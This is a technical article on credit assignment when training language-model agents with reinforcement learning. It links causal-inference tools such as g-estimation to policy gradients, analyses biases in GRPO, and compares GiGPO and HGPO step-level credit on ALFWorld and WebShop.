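Blips divide outcomes similarly. Chen and colleagues write the average gain from replacing the observed decisions with a new regime as a sum over decisions, where each term is the blip of the regime's choice minus the blip of the actual choice. They note that such effects could be useful for credit assignment. Luck doesn't appear in this equation because the equation describes averages, and luck averages zero. Averaging the skill-and-luck equation over the runs of a new policy also removes luck, and leaves the new policy's gain as a sum of advantages.

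An action's advantage is its blip minus the policy's average blip in the same state, if the advantage and the blips are defined with the same continuation policy. After a crash, the debugger's blip is 0.10 and the agent uses the debugger 80% of the time, so the average blip is 0.08 and the debugger's advantage is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02.

The two sums nevertheless divide the gain differently between the decisions. Suppose the coding agent switches to always reading first and always using the debugger, which raises its success rate by 0.156, from 0.644 to 0.800. The blip version uses the states in the old runs, with the new policy making the later decisions. Reading first then contributes 0.100 and the debugger 0.056. The advantage version uses the states the new policy reaches, with the old policy making the later decisions, so reading first contributes 0.088 and the debugger 0.068.

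### Learning from old runs

If all the runs come from the current policy, leaving luck out of the fit adds noise but no bias. If the runs come from an earlier version of the policy, it can also add bias, as a small example from Pan and Schölkopf shows. A coin flip ends half of all runs with a score of 0. In the other half, the agent picks between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0, so the true difference between the actions is 1. Suppose the old policy picked each action half the time and the current one picks the better action 90% of the time. A fit that ignores luck would estimate the difference as only 0.45, by Pan and Schölkopf's formulas. A fit that includes luck recovers the true effects if the old runs cover every possible transition, and it doesn't need the old policy's action probabilities.

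Pan and Schölkopf then tested how much this matters in MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. They trained agents for 10 million frames on stored runs from earlier versions of the policy and repeated each experiment with 20 random seeds. The training methods differed only in how they estimated the value of actions. One ignored the effects of both later actions and chance, DAE corrected for later actions, and an extended DAE corrected for both. They compared these with Tree Backup, an established method for learning from old runs. The table gives average scores when each fit covered up to 32 steps.

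| Game | Random events | No correction | DAE (actions) | Extended DAE (actions and chance) | Tree Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Yes | 2 | 215 | 269 | 39 |
| Freeway | Yes | 8 | 59 | 63 | 5 |
| Seaquest | Yes | 4 | 822 | 1,225 | 266 |
| Breakout | No | 3,179 | 8,120 | 7,372 | 10,140 |
| Space Invaders | No | 308 | 12,560 | 14,970 | 17,374 |

Correcting for actions helped greatly in every game, and correcting for chance helped further in all three games with random events. In the other two games, Tree Backup did best at this length. The chance correction also helped in Space Invaders, which has no random events. Pan and Schölkopf think this is because the agent can't see the whole state of the game, so it is useful to model the hidden part as chance. A coding agent is in a similar position when a command fails because of a file it has never opened.

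This is an early result from small games, and the scores measure how well the agents played, not how accurately the method estimated each action's effect. The correction for chance also requires a second model that learns which states can follow each action, which raised the training time from about 2 hours to about 15. In MinAtar, that model only has to predict a small grid of pixels, but for a coding agent it would have to predict the output of arbitrary commands.

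## Theory of whole-run rewards: what an agent's own random choices reveal

An analyst working from patient records has to estimate each propensity and hope that the records contain every reason for treatment, but a developer training an agent can know the exact propensities and everything they depended on. At each step, the language model uses its prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token, and a random number generator picks a token according to those probabilities. If the developer stores the prompt, the probabilities and the choice, the agent's runs amount to a large micro-randomized trial.

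### Sampling as randomization

Given the prompt, the agent's action depends only on the random number. That number is unrelated to the task's difficulty and to how the run would end under each option, so sequential exchangeability holds by design. Positivity also holds, at least formally, because the model gives every token some probability, however small.

Hidden parts of the environment don't change this. A file the agent has never opened may decide whether the tests pass, but it can affect the agent's choice only through text in the prompt, which the developer also has. In Zhang's example, where you couldn't learn even the sign of an action's effect from the log, a hidden variable determined the action. That can't happen if the log contains everything the model read.

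The developer needs the exact prompt the model received, because the software that runs agents may shorten old command outputs or add notes from an earlier session before it calls the model. If the log holds the full transcript but the model received a shortened one, the developer will calculate probabilities for the wrong history.

An action such as a shell command usually consists of many tokens. The action's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Because training works with log-probabilities, the updates for the tokens add up to the update for the action. We can therefore treat the whole action as one decision.

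### From the policy gradient to g-estimation

The policy gradient is the rate at which the average final outcome changes as training adjusts the model's parameters. Suppose that an agent picks between two options, A = 1 and A = 0, and that its policy is logistic:

p(H) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·f(H)))

Here f(H) is a list of features of the history, and θ contains one adjustable parameter per feature. The gradient follows in five steps.

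1. The average outcome is a sum over all possible runs, in which each run contributes its probability times its outcome Y.
2. The derivative of a run's probability is that probability times the derivative of its logarithm. The gradient is therefore the average, over runs, of Y times the derivative of the run's log-probability.
3. A run's log-probability has one term for each action and one for each response from the environment. Only the terms for actions depend on θ.
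4. If A = 1, the derivative of log p is (1 − p)·f(H). If A = 0, the derivative of log(1 − p) is −p·f(H). Both equal (A − p)·f(H).
5. A − p averages zero at every history, so subtracting a baseline b from Y doesn't change the average, provided that b doesn't depend on the action.

Each decision in a run therefore contributes this term to the update:

(A − p) · f(H) · (Y − b)

G-estimation looks for the value of ψ that solves a similar equation:

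Σ (A − p) · d(H) · (U(ψ) − g(H)) = 0

| Policy gradient | G-estimation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A − p | A − p | Compares the choice with its probability |
| f(H) | d(H) | Links the decision to particular parameters |
| b | g(H) | Predicts the outcome, to reduce noise |
| Y | U(ψ) | The outcome, in g-estimation after removing supposed effects |

Suppose we guess that the current decision has no effect, and leave all later decisions to the current policy. We then subtract nothing from the outcome, so U(ψ) is Y. Replacing d with f and g with b turns the left-hand side of the g-estimation equation into the policy gradient. If the decision really has no effect, the sum is zero on average. Otherwise, the sign of its average shows which option is better. G-estimation then solves for the size of the effect, whereas training takes a small step toward the better option, samples new runs and repeats.

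At a given history, the average of the term (without the factor f) is:

E[(A − p)(Y − b) | H] = p(1 − p) × (E[Y | H, A = 1] − E[Y | H, A = 0])

Option 1's expected push is the effect of the decision multiplied by p(1 − p), the same factor that g-estimation divides by. It also equals the option's probability times its advantage, a formula that holds for each option when there are more than two.

Biostatisticians interpret their own trials similarly. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021) describes a regression with the same centering, in which the treatment probability can vary over time. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains that the sign of the estimated effect indicates whether sending a treatment more or less often than in the trial would improve the short-term outcome. A policy gradient uses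 the same information to change the probabilities automatically.

### Why no later effects need subtracting

G-estimation usually removes the effects of later treatments because its continuation policy is "no further treatment". Training instead requires an estimate of what an action achieves when the current policy makes all later decisions. That policy produced the runs, so the recorded outcomes already include the effects of its later decisions and don't need this adjustment.

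In the two-decision coding example, the agent starts by reading the code half the time, and the expected update for that choice is 0.25 × 0.176 = 0.044. If the developer subtracted the debugger's effect, the result would describe an agent that never uses the debugger, whereas the agent in training sometimes does.

Qian's simulations show how much the choice of continuation can matter. Each simulated person had 30 decision points, and the goal was to estimate a treatment's effect on the final outcome when later treatments follow the trial's own randomization. Qian's estimator had almost no bias with as few as 30 people. Standard g-estimation had substantial bias, even with the correct form for the propensities, because it estimates the effect of a treatment with no further treatment after it.

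### Whether whole-run credit punishes good actions

Whole-run credit penalizes good actions in individual runs that fail, which is the common complaint about it. In the coding example, using the debugger after a crash raises the success rate from 0.3 to 0.4, but 60% of those runs still fail. With the overall success rate of 0.644 as the baseline, the debugger's average credit after a crash is 0.4 − 0.644 = −0.244.

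Training still makes the agent more likely to use the debugger, because skipping it has an even lower average credit, −0.344. The table shows how this works for the 400 runs in a thousand that crash.

| Choice after a crash | Result | Runs | Credit | A − p | Total push towards the debugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger | Pass | 128 | +0.356 | +0.2 | +9.11 |
| Debugger | Fail | 192 | −0.644 | +0.2 | −24.73 |
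| No debugger | Pass | 24 | +0.356 | −0.8 | −6.84 |
| No debugger | Fail | 56 | −0.644 | −0.8 | +28.85 |

The total is about +6.4, or +0.016 per crashed run. Penalties for skipping the debugger are rarer than penalties for using it, but each one moves the policy four times as far because the agent was already likely to use the debugger.

Runs in the good state also average +0.016, so this is the expected update across all runs. It has the right sign, even though the success rate is 0.19 lower with the debugger in the raw comparison. The update avoids this confounding because it compares each choice with the probability of that choice in the same state.

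Zhang's example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 works out similarly. If the mistake has made success impossible, every later action gets the same negative credit whichever one the agent picks, so these penalties cancel out on average. If some later actions can still rescue the run, they become more likely on average. Only the mistake becomes less likely on average, provided the agent had a better option at turn 3.

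A real model shares its parameters across histories, so each update combines effects from many of them. An update can make a good action at a rare history less likely because similar actions do harm at common histories. The update still points towards a higher average success rate.

### How many runs it takes

The complaint is better understood as one about noise. The debugger's expected update is 0.016, but the update from a single run has a standard deviation of about 0.19. The average update over a group of eight runs would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time. About 560 runs are needed for the expected update to be two standard errors from zero.

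| Baseline | Standard deviation per run | Runs for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | About 1,640 |
| Overall success rate (0.644) | 0.19 | About 560 |
| Success rate in the current state (0.82 or 0.38) | 0.16 | About 380 |

All three baselines give the same expected update, but the last is less noisy because it removes the part of the outcome that the crash had already determined. Reading the code first has a larger effect, and the agent does it with probability one half, so about 115 runs are enough for that decision when the baseline is the overall success rate.

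Longer runs make a single decision's effect harder to detect. Suppose an agent makes every decision by coin flip, and each good choice adds the same amount to the final score. The other decisions then add noise to the estimate of any one decision's effect. Getting that estimate two standard errors from zero takes about four times as many runs as there are decisions in a run, or 200 runs for fifty decisions. This assumes that chance in the environment plays no part. If chance accounts for 90% of the variance in scores, the figure rises to about 2,000.

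The variance of a pass-or-fail outcome never exceeds 0.25, so the noise can't keep growing as the number of decisions grows. The effects have to shrink instead. If fifty coin-flip decisions matter equally, each can change the success rate by at most about 14 percentage points on average.

Tendencies that recur throughout a run are much easier to learn. If a single parameter controls all fifty choices, their small effects add up within each run. In the same example, about 8 runs would then be enough without randomness in the environment, and about 44 with it. This suggests that an agent trained with whole-run credit can learn a general habit, such as checking its edits, long before it learns what to do at one particular point. It may also help explain why such a crude signal works as well as it does.

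Medical trials have far fewer final outcomes, and HeartSteps had one per participant. Qian estimated that a suggestion in the first five weeks raised the average daily step count in week six by 69 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −107 to 245. For the first suggestion, the estimate was 344 steps, with an interval from −74 to 761. A developer training an agent can narrow such intervals by sampling more runs.

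### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a widely used form of the group-based training described at the start. A run's credit is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. GRPO also specifies how the runs and credits become updates:

1. Sample each group from a frozen copy of the policy. The original experiment used 64 answers per question.
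2. Raise or lower each token's probability according to the credit, but ignore the incentive to move a probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion (clipping).
3. Average over the tokens in each answer, and add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a critic as its baseline. The critic is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when only the last token gets a score. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In the original experiment, GRPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

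The group's average reward includes the reward of the run it is compared with, so it isn't quite independent of that run's actions, but this is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, shows that subtracting the full group's average is the same as subtracting the average of the other runs, apart from a constant factor. With eight runs, using the full average makes every update seven-eighths as large without changing its direction.

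### What breaks the guarantee

The expected update has the right direction only if the algorithm uses the term (A − p)·f(H)·(Y − b) unchanged. GRPO changes it in several ways, and other common practices change it further.

#### Dividing by the group's spread

GRPO divides credits by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives extra weight to tasks that the model almost always passes or almost always fails. If seven of eight runs pass, the standard deviation is 0.33 and every credit triples, whereas if four pass, it is 0.5 and the credits double. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, uses the seven-to-one split to illustrate the effect, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias.

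The division mainly changes the size of the update within one task, but it can reverse the update's direction across tasks. Suppose that half of the tasks have a 50% success rate and half have a 95% success rate. A new habit raises success by 4 percentage points on the harder tasks and lowers it by 2 points on the easier ones, so average success rises. After division by the standard deviation, the gain counts as 0.04/0.5 = 0.080 and the loss as 0.02/0.218 = 0.092, so training would discourage the habit.

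#### Dividing by length

Averaging the loss over the tokens in an answer gives each token in a long wrong answer a smaller penalty than each token in a short one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that this favours short answers among correct ones and long answers among wrong ones, and that many open-source implementations of PPO have the same flaw.

The agent's actions affect the run's length, so the update no longer measures their effect on Y alone. Suppose runs from a difficult history have an average credit of −0.2. That is −0.004 per turn over 50 equally long turns, but −0.002 over 100. An action that doubles the run's length without improving its chance of success would therefore look beneficial.

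*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both divisions. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this reduces the biases but makes the updates noisier. In an experiment with research agents, *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) found no clear gain from removing the divisions.

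#### Stale data

Developers often update a policy several times from one batch of runs, so after the first update it is no longer the policy that produced the runs. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that GRPO compensates by weighting each token by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one.

That ratio corrects only the probability of the current token. The histories and all later decisions still come from the old policy, so the update estimates the effect of an action when the old policy continues the run. This estimate is nearly right after a small policy change, but it can mislead if the new policy has become much better at using the action.

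An exact correction would multiply the ratios for every action in the run. If each of fifty actions is 10% more likely under the new policy, the run's weight is 1.1^50, or about 117, and a few such runs would dominate the update. The alternative is to collect new runs for every update. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* did this, using the average reward of the other runs as the baseline, and its agents performed much better than with GRPO. The paper attributes the improvement mainly to the fresh data.

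#### Clipping

If GRPO's clipping limit is 20%, runs with positive credit stop raising a token's probability once it is more than 1.2 times as likely as when it was sampled, but runs with negative credit can still lower it. The average of the remaining updates is therefore biased against the token, even if the token is a good choice.

Clipping is meant to stop one batch from changing the policy too much. On the first update after sampling, every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. In later updates, it restricts rare options most. An option that rises from 1% to 1.3% exceeds the limit, whereas one that starts at 50% can rise to 60%.

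#### Wrong probabilities

Many systems use truncated sampling, which discards unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. If the developer calculates the update from the untruncated probabilities, the centering is off. Let p be the probability that the agent really used and p̂ the one in the update. The average at a given history becomes:

p(1 − p) × effect + (p − p̂) × (E[Y | H] − b)

The second part is a bias unrelated to the merits of the action. Suppose the model gives the debugger a probability of 0.95 after a crash, but truncation removes the alternative. The agent then always uses the debugger and succeeds 40% of the time. With a baseline of 0.65, the average update is 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.65) = −0.0125. Training would discourage the debugger, even though it is the better option, because the success rate after a crash is below the baseline. The runs would contain no evidence about the alternative.

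The bias disappears if either the probability or the baseline is correct, as with g-estimation's double robustness. The simplest fix is to log the probabilities after truncation and use those, although the agent still won't try the options that truncation removes.

#### A critic in place of the outcome

A critic used as a baseline can be badly wrong without biasing the update, as long as its prediction doesn't use the action or anything that happens after it. Some methods also credit an action using the critic's prediction after it instead of the final outcome, which avoids waiting for the noisy end of the run. The update then estimates the action's effect on the prediction rather than on the outcome.

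A critic that has learned from the coding runs but ignores whether the program crashed predicts success rates of 0.536 for runs that used the debugger and 0.729 for runs that didn't. If these predictions replace the outcome, the debugger's expected update is 0.16 × (0.536 − 0.729) = −0.031, which has the wrong sign. If the same critic predicts the outcome before the choice and serves only as a baseline, the expected update is still +0.016, and the critic's error only increases the number of runs needed.

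PPO usually combines the two uses, and a setting controls how much of the real outcome it keeps. Replacing more of the outcome with the critic's estimates reduces noise but makes the update depend more on the critic's accuracy.

#### Near-deterministic policies

When a policy almost always picks the same option, the update remains unbiased but carries little information. The signal shrinks in proportion to p(1 − p), and the noise only in proportion to its square root. For an effect of 0.10 on a pass-or-fail outcome with a success rate near one half, the number of runs for two standard errors is roughly:

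| Probability of the usual option | Runs that reach this history |
|---|---|
| 50% | 400 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 |

An option that the agent chooses with 1% probability in each run has only an 8% chance of appearing in a group of eight runs, so training may take a long time to rediscover a good option that has become this rare.

### Learning effects from a whole training log

A developer might want to use the log of a training run to estimate which decisions mattered, but the policy kept changing during the run in response to earlier results. Syrgkanis and Zhan (2023) studied this situation in *Post Reinforcement Learning Inference*, for data in which the system recorded its action probabilities when it acted.

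The g-estimation equation still holds. Each term compares a choice with the probability the policy gave it at the time, so the term averages zero at the true effect, whatever happened before. But the usual confidence intervals can fail. The amount of information per run depends on how quickly the policy settled on one option, which depends partly on luck in the early runs, so the estimates may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples. In simulations, the unweighted intervals contained the true value too rarely in some cases and were wider than necessary in others.

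Syrgkanis and Zhan restore normality by weighting each term to even out its variance, using only information available before the choice. If the outcome's unexplained variance is constant, the weight for a two-option decision is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). A term from when p was 0.99 gets about five times the weight of one from when p was 0.5. In the simulations, the weighted intervals contained the true value almost exactly as often as they should. The theory assumes that the current action doesn't affect the unexplained variance, an assumption that holds only approximately for pass-or-fail outcomes.

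It also requires the agent to keep exploring. Suppose the variance of the agent's choices falls no faster than t^(−α), where t counts the decisions so far. The guaranteed rate of convergence is useful only if α times the number of decisions per run is below 1. With fifty decisions per run, α must be below 0.02. At that limit, the variance could fall by only about a quarter over the first million decisions. An agent that soon settles into fixed habits would violate this condition, so its log might not support reliable intervals for every decision.

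### Whether final outcomes contain enough information

Training may not find a good policy in a reasonable number of runs, even if its updates point in the right direction on average. Two theoretical papers from 2025 analyze how much harder the problem becomes when the learner sees only a run's total reward instead of a reward for each step.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a fixed set of n runs. Their method searches a class of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals. It then uses those step rewards to predict how well a different policy would do. With high probability, the error in that prediction is at most a constant times

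H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the permitted chance of failure. C measures coverage as the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new policy reaches them to how often the old one does. The theorem requires that the runs be independent and come from a single policy, and that the true reward function be among the candidates.

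Under these conditions, learning from totals is no harder than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of H. This is surprising because errors in the fitted rewards could cancel, with one step 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low. The proof relies on runs that pass through the same state. Once a run reaches that state, what happens next doesn't depend on how it got there, so many different beginnings combine with many different endings. The errors can cancel in all of these combinations only if the total error before the state and the total error after it are both nearly constant.

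The result is less useful for language-model agents. If the state is the whole text so far, two runs share a state only if they have been identical until then. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of states is then the same as coverage of entire runs. If a new policy is twice as likely to take each of fifty actions, C can reach 2^50, or about 10^15, which makes the bound useless. The theorem is more informative when different routes lead to the same state, as when two sequences of edits produce identical files and it no longer matters which sequence was used.

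The comparison also concerns rewards that actually add up over the run. When hidden tests score only the finished program, the natural step rewards are zero for every step except the last, which gets the test result. These step rewards add no information to the final outcome, and they differ from a judge's estimates of how useful each step was.

Jia and colleagues prove that if the step reward is the advantage under any fixed policy, the policy that maximizes the total reward is also the best policy for the original task. This follows because a new policy's gain over the fixed one is a sum of advantages. A small example shows that using expected outcomes as the step reward doesn't guarantee the same result.

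Suppose an agent first chooses between two plans. The ambitious plan leads to a choice between an action that always succeeds and one that always fails. The safe plan succeeds 80% of the time whatever the agent does next. A policy that chooses at random succeeds 50% of the time with the ambitious plan, 80% with the safe one and 65% overall.

| Best sequence with each plan | True success rate | Sum of expected outcomes | Sum of advantages |
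|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 1.0 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.50 = 0.35 |
| Safe | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | +0.15 + 0.00 = 0.15 |

Rewarding expected outcomes favours the safe plan because it counts the same good prospects twice. Rewarding advantages identifies the better plan.

The other paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), lets the learner choose which runs to collect. Its algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after a number of runs proportional to C × H³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and the complexity of the candidate functions. C is again a coverage measure, but here it depends on how well a single distribution of states and actions could cover everything the candidate policies might do. The candidate functions must include the true reward and value functions, and a second class of functions must be rich enough to represent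 each step of the backward calculation. If the environment is deterministic, a simpler algorithm works without the second class.

The algorithm needs only about H times as many runs as a comparable algorithm with step rewards, but it is very different from GRPO. It tries the policy with the highest predicted return under any estimate that still fits the data, and it fits the reward and value functions together. The paper shows that fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail completely, because the agent may never collect the runs that would correct the model. The joint search also requires too much computation for a large model.

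Without good coverage, learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more runs than learning from step rewards. The paper constructs a family of tasks with two steps, known transitions and a reward that depends on d unknown numbers. About d²/ε² runs are enough with the reward for each step, but with only the total, any algorithm needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with d. The proof shows that these tasks are as hard as a known problem in which the score is the same for every choice that isn't close to one hidden direction. An agent has a similar problem when every sampled run of a task fails. The expected update may still be in the right direction, but the agent can't work out that direction from the failed runs.

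## Training experiments that compare actions taken at the same point

Whole-run credit becomes less noisy if the baseline reflects the agent's current state, but training a critic to estimate that baseline takes a lot of computation. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calculates it from the runs themselves. This works because the environment often returns to the same state, as when a shopping agent goes back to a page of search results, even though the agent's full history rarely repeats.

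### How GiGPO works

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO) adds a second credit to GRPO's whole-run credit:

1. Sample eight runs of one task from the same starting state, and calculate whole-run credit as usual.
2. Collect all visits to the same state into a group, including repeat visits within one run.
3. Score each visit by γ^(T−t) × Y, where T − t is the number of steps left in the run. The discount γ is at most 1, so a success counts for less the longer it takes.
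4. Subtract the group's mean score, and optionally divide by the group's spread. The result is the step credit.
5. Add the step credit to the whole-run credit.

In one illustration, a shopping agent opens the wrong item, returns to the search results, opens the right item and succeeds. In another run, it clicks "next page" on the same results and fails. Opening the right item gets the highest step credit, opening the wrong item gets less, and clicking "next page" gets the least.

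This corresponds to stratifying patients by their current condition, which means comparing patients with similar CD4 counts who got different treatments. In the coding example, stratifying by the crash hid the benefit of reading the code first because the crash came after that decision. GiGPO avoids this mistake by grouping decisions by the state in which the agent made them. The current policy makes all decisions after the one being compared.

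When the baseline is the 38% success rate after a crash, using the debugger gets an average credit of +0.02 and skipping it gets −0.08. Both were negative with whole-run credit.

Feng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores with up to 50 steps per run, and WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.1 million products. The table gives success rates averaged over three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.3 to 5.2 points.

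| Model and benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO, divided by spread | GiGPO, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.7% | 86.1% |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 56.8% | 65.0% | 67.4% |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.8% | 90.2% |
| 7 billion, WebShop | 66.1% | 72.8% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations added about half a second to a training iteration of six minutes.

Later experiments mostly agree. In *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Fan and Liu (2026) reran both methods on the smaller model and found gains of about 10 points on each benchmark. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 26 points on WebShop with the newer Qwen3-1.7B, but none on ALFWorld. Baselines also differ between papers, so a method's score is best compared with others from the same paper. For example, the 7-billion-parameter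 model trained with GRPO scores 66.1% on WebShop in Feng and colleagues' paper and 75.4% in *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026).

### The same state after different histories

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent has to put a cooled pot on a stove. In several runs, the agent arrives at a sink and sees text that lists an apple, an egg and a lettuce. The text doesn't show whether the agent has already cooled the pot. GiGPO puts all these visits in one group, although an agent with a cooled pot is much closer to finishing.

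He, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, call this problem context inconsistency. Their agents see the current state and a short memory of the last K steps, so the prompt can differ between two visits to the same state. The researchers compared GiGPO's credits with credits from "Oracle" groups, in which both the state and the remembered history match. The step credits differed notably from the Oracle credits, and whole-run credits differed much more.

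Training only on Oracle groups isn't practical because few steps have an exact match. The table shows the share of steps with at least one exact match, for the 1.5-billion-parameter model with K = 4.

| Earlier states that must also match | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 90% |
| 1 | 77% | 59% |
| 2 | 54% | 40% |
| 3 | 34% | 21% |
| 4 | 19% | 9% |

He and colleagues tried using only Oracle steps, and the training failed. Their method, Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization (HGPO), instead calculates a step credit at every depth of matching and takes a weighted average. A group that matches k earlier states gets a weight proportional to (k + 1)^α, with α = 1 by default. With K = 2, the weights for k = 0, 1 and 2 are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. HGPO leaves out whole-run credit.

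| Model and benchmark | GiGPO, K = 2 | HGPO, K = 2 | GiGPO, K = 4 | HGPO, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld | 90.2% | 92.8% | 93.3% | 94.9% |
| 1.5 billion, ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 84.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% | 92.1% |
| 1.5 billion, WebShop | 66.5% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 78.1% |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld | 93.3% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| 7 billion, ALFWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 92.2% | 92.1% | 95.2% | 94.9% |
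| 7 billion, WebShop | 77.6% | 78.5% | 77.8% | 79.3% |

The gains are clearest for the small model, though on WebShop, giving GiGPO a longer memory helped that model more than switching to HGPO did. In the ablations with K = 2, HGPO scored higher on WebShop when He and colleagues removed the history matching (73.2%), and higher still when they added whole-run credit (76.8%). With K = 4, both changes lowered its score.

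### Does the mismatch bias training?

Mismatched histories bias the credits, as He and colleagues argue, but their conclusion that this degrades training doesn't follow. A baseline that doesn't depend on the agent's action can be badly wrong without biasing the expected update, as explained in the theory of whole-run rewards. The mean of other runs' outcomes is such a baseline, whatever those runs' histories.

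Suppose that in half of the runs that reach the sink, the agent has already cooled the pot. Those runs succeed 80% of the time and the rest succeed 20% of the time, whether or not the agent rinses the pot. The agent rinses it in 10% of the runs where the pot has been cooled and in 90% of the others. Runs with rinsing then succeed 26% of the time and runs without it succeed 74% of the time, so an analyst who stratified only by the text at the sink would conclude that rinsing greatly lowers the chance of success.

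This mistake doesn't occur in the policy update. With the group's mean of 0.5 as the baseline, an agent with a cooled pot gets an average credit of +0.3 whether it rinses or not. The true advantage of both actions is zero, so each credit is off by 0.3. But these errors cancel in the expected push towards rinsing, which is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0. They also cancel for agents without a cooled pot.

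The mismatch adds noise to the update. The variance of the update is proportional to the mean squared gap between outcome and baseline, which is 0.16 with the correct baseline for each history and 0.25 with the shared one. A mean of few runs is itself noisy, so matching histories helps only if enough runs match. The mean squared gap is about 0.29 when the baseline is the mean of seven other runs in a mixed group, 0.21 with three matching runs, and 0.32 with only one. HGPO's average over several depths is a sensible compromise between the noise from mismatched histories and the noise from averaging too few runs.

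#### Dividing by the spread

The algorithm can introduce bias when it divides credits by the group's spread. In a group of two visits, the division gives equal and opposite credits of a fixed size, whether one run passed and the other failed or one only finished a step sooner. This can distort learning across states in the same way that GRPO's division does across tasks.

In practice, the effect seems small. Removing the division by the spread changed GiGPO's success rates by at most 2.4 points in Feng and colleagues' experiments and 2.1 points in Wang and colleagues'. The effect is also unlikely to explain HGPO's gains, since HGPO also divides by the spread and its matched groups are smaller.

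#### Repeat visits within a run

The other source of bias is a run that returns to the same state. The later visits depend on the agent's first action there, but they also enter the baseline for that action. This must have happened often in Feng and colleagues' ALFWorld training. Each task had only eight runs, so any group of ten or more visits to a state must include repeats. Such groups made up about 22% of all groups at iteration 10 and 15% at iteration 75.

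Suppose an agent without a cooled pot reaches the sink, and the group contains seven visits from other runs. If the agent doesn't come back, its average credit is 7/8 × (−0.3) = −0.26. If it returns twice, its own outcome enters the mean three times and its average credit is 7/10 × (−0.3) = −0.21. Training would favour returning to the sink, even if this doesn't improve the chance of success. Here the mismatch in histories does contribute to a bias, because the baseline depends on the action.

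Discounting can also give a useful action negative credit because it came earlier. Suppose a successful run visits a page twice, ten steps and four steps before the end, and no other run visits it. With a discount of 0.95, the scores are 0.60 and 0.81, so the earlier action gets negative step credit and the later one positive. This is reasonable if the first action was a wrong click, but not if the agent left the page to check a detail it needed to make the right choice.

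#### What this can explain

GiGPO's gains over GRPO, about 7 to 14 points in the original experiments, could occur even if GRPO's baseline were unbiased, because a baseline closer to the state's success rate makes learning less noisy and discounting favors shorter runs.

HGPO's smaller gains could come from less noise or from less of the bias that repeat visits cause. A second visit usually follows different states from the first, so matching histories puts most repeat visits in different groups. The bias explanation would fit the larger gains for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose runs He and colleagues describe as longer and more redundant. A direct test would keep GiGPO's groups but leave a run's own visits out of its baseline.

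It is also unclear how reliable the gains are. In Fan and Liu's reruns, HGPO beat GiGPO on ALFWorld (87.8% against 85.5%) but did worse on WebShop (65.6% against 67.6%). Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with two Qwen3 models, and with the smaller one the WebShop score dropped from 64.6% to 43.4%.

A higher success rate also does not show that a method assigns credit more accurately. *TAPO* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) kept GRPO's whole-run credit and added a second training task, predicting what the model will see after each action. The small model's WebShop success rate rose from 56.8% to 66.2%, almost as much as with GiGPO.

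### States visited only once

If a state appears only once across the eight runs, the group's mean is that visit's own score, so the step credit is zero. Positivity fails in this sample because the agent could have chosen another action in that state, but none of the runs shows what would have happened.

How often steps share a state depends on the benchmark and on what counts as the same state. Feng and colleagues found that less than 35% of groups in ALFWorld contained a single visit. Those groups hold a much smaller share of steps, because the other groups contain more steps each. In He and colleagues' experiments, only 3% of ALFWorld steps and 10% of WebShop steps had no match for the current state. *Back to the Definition* (2026) reports average group sizes of about five on ALFWorld and four on WebShop, but reports only that more than 60% of steps were in groups of at least two.

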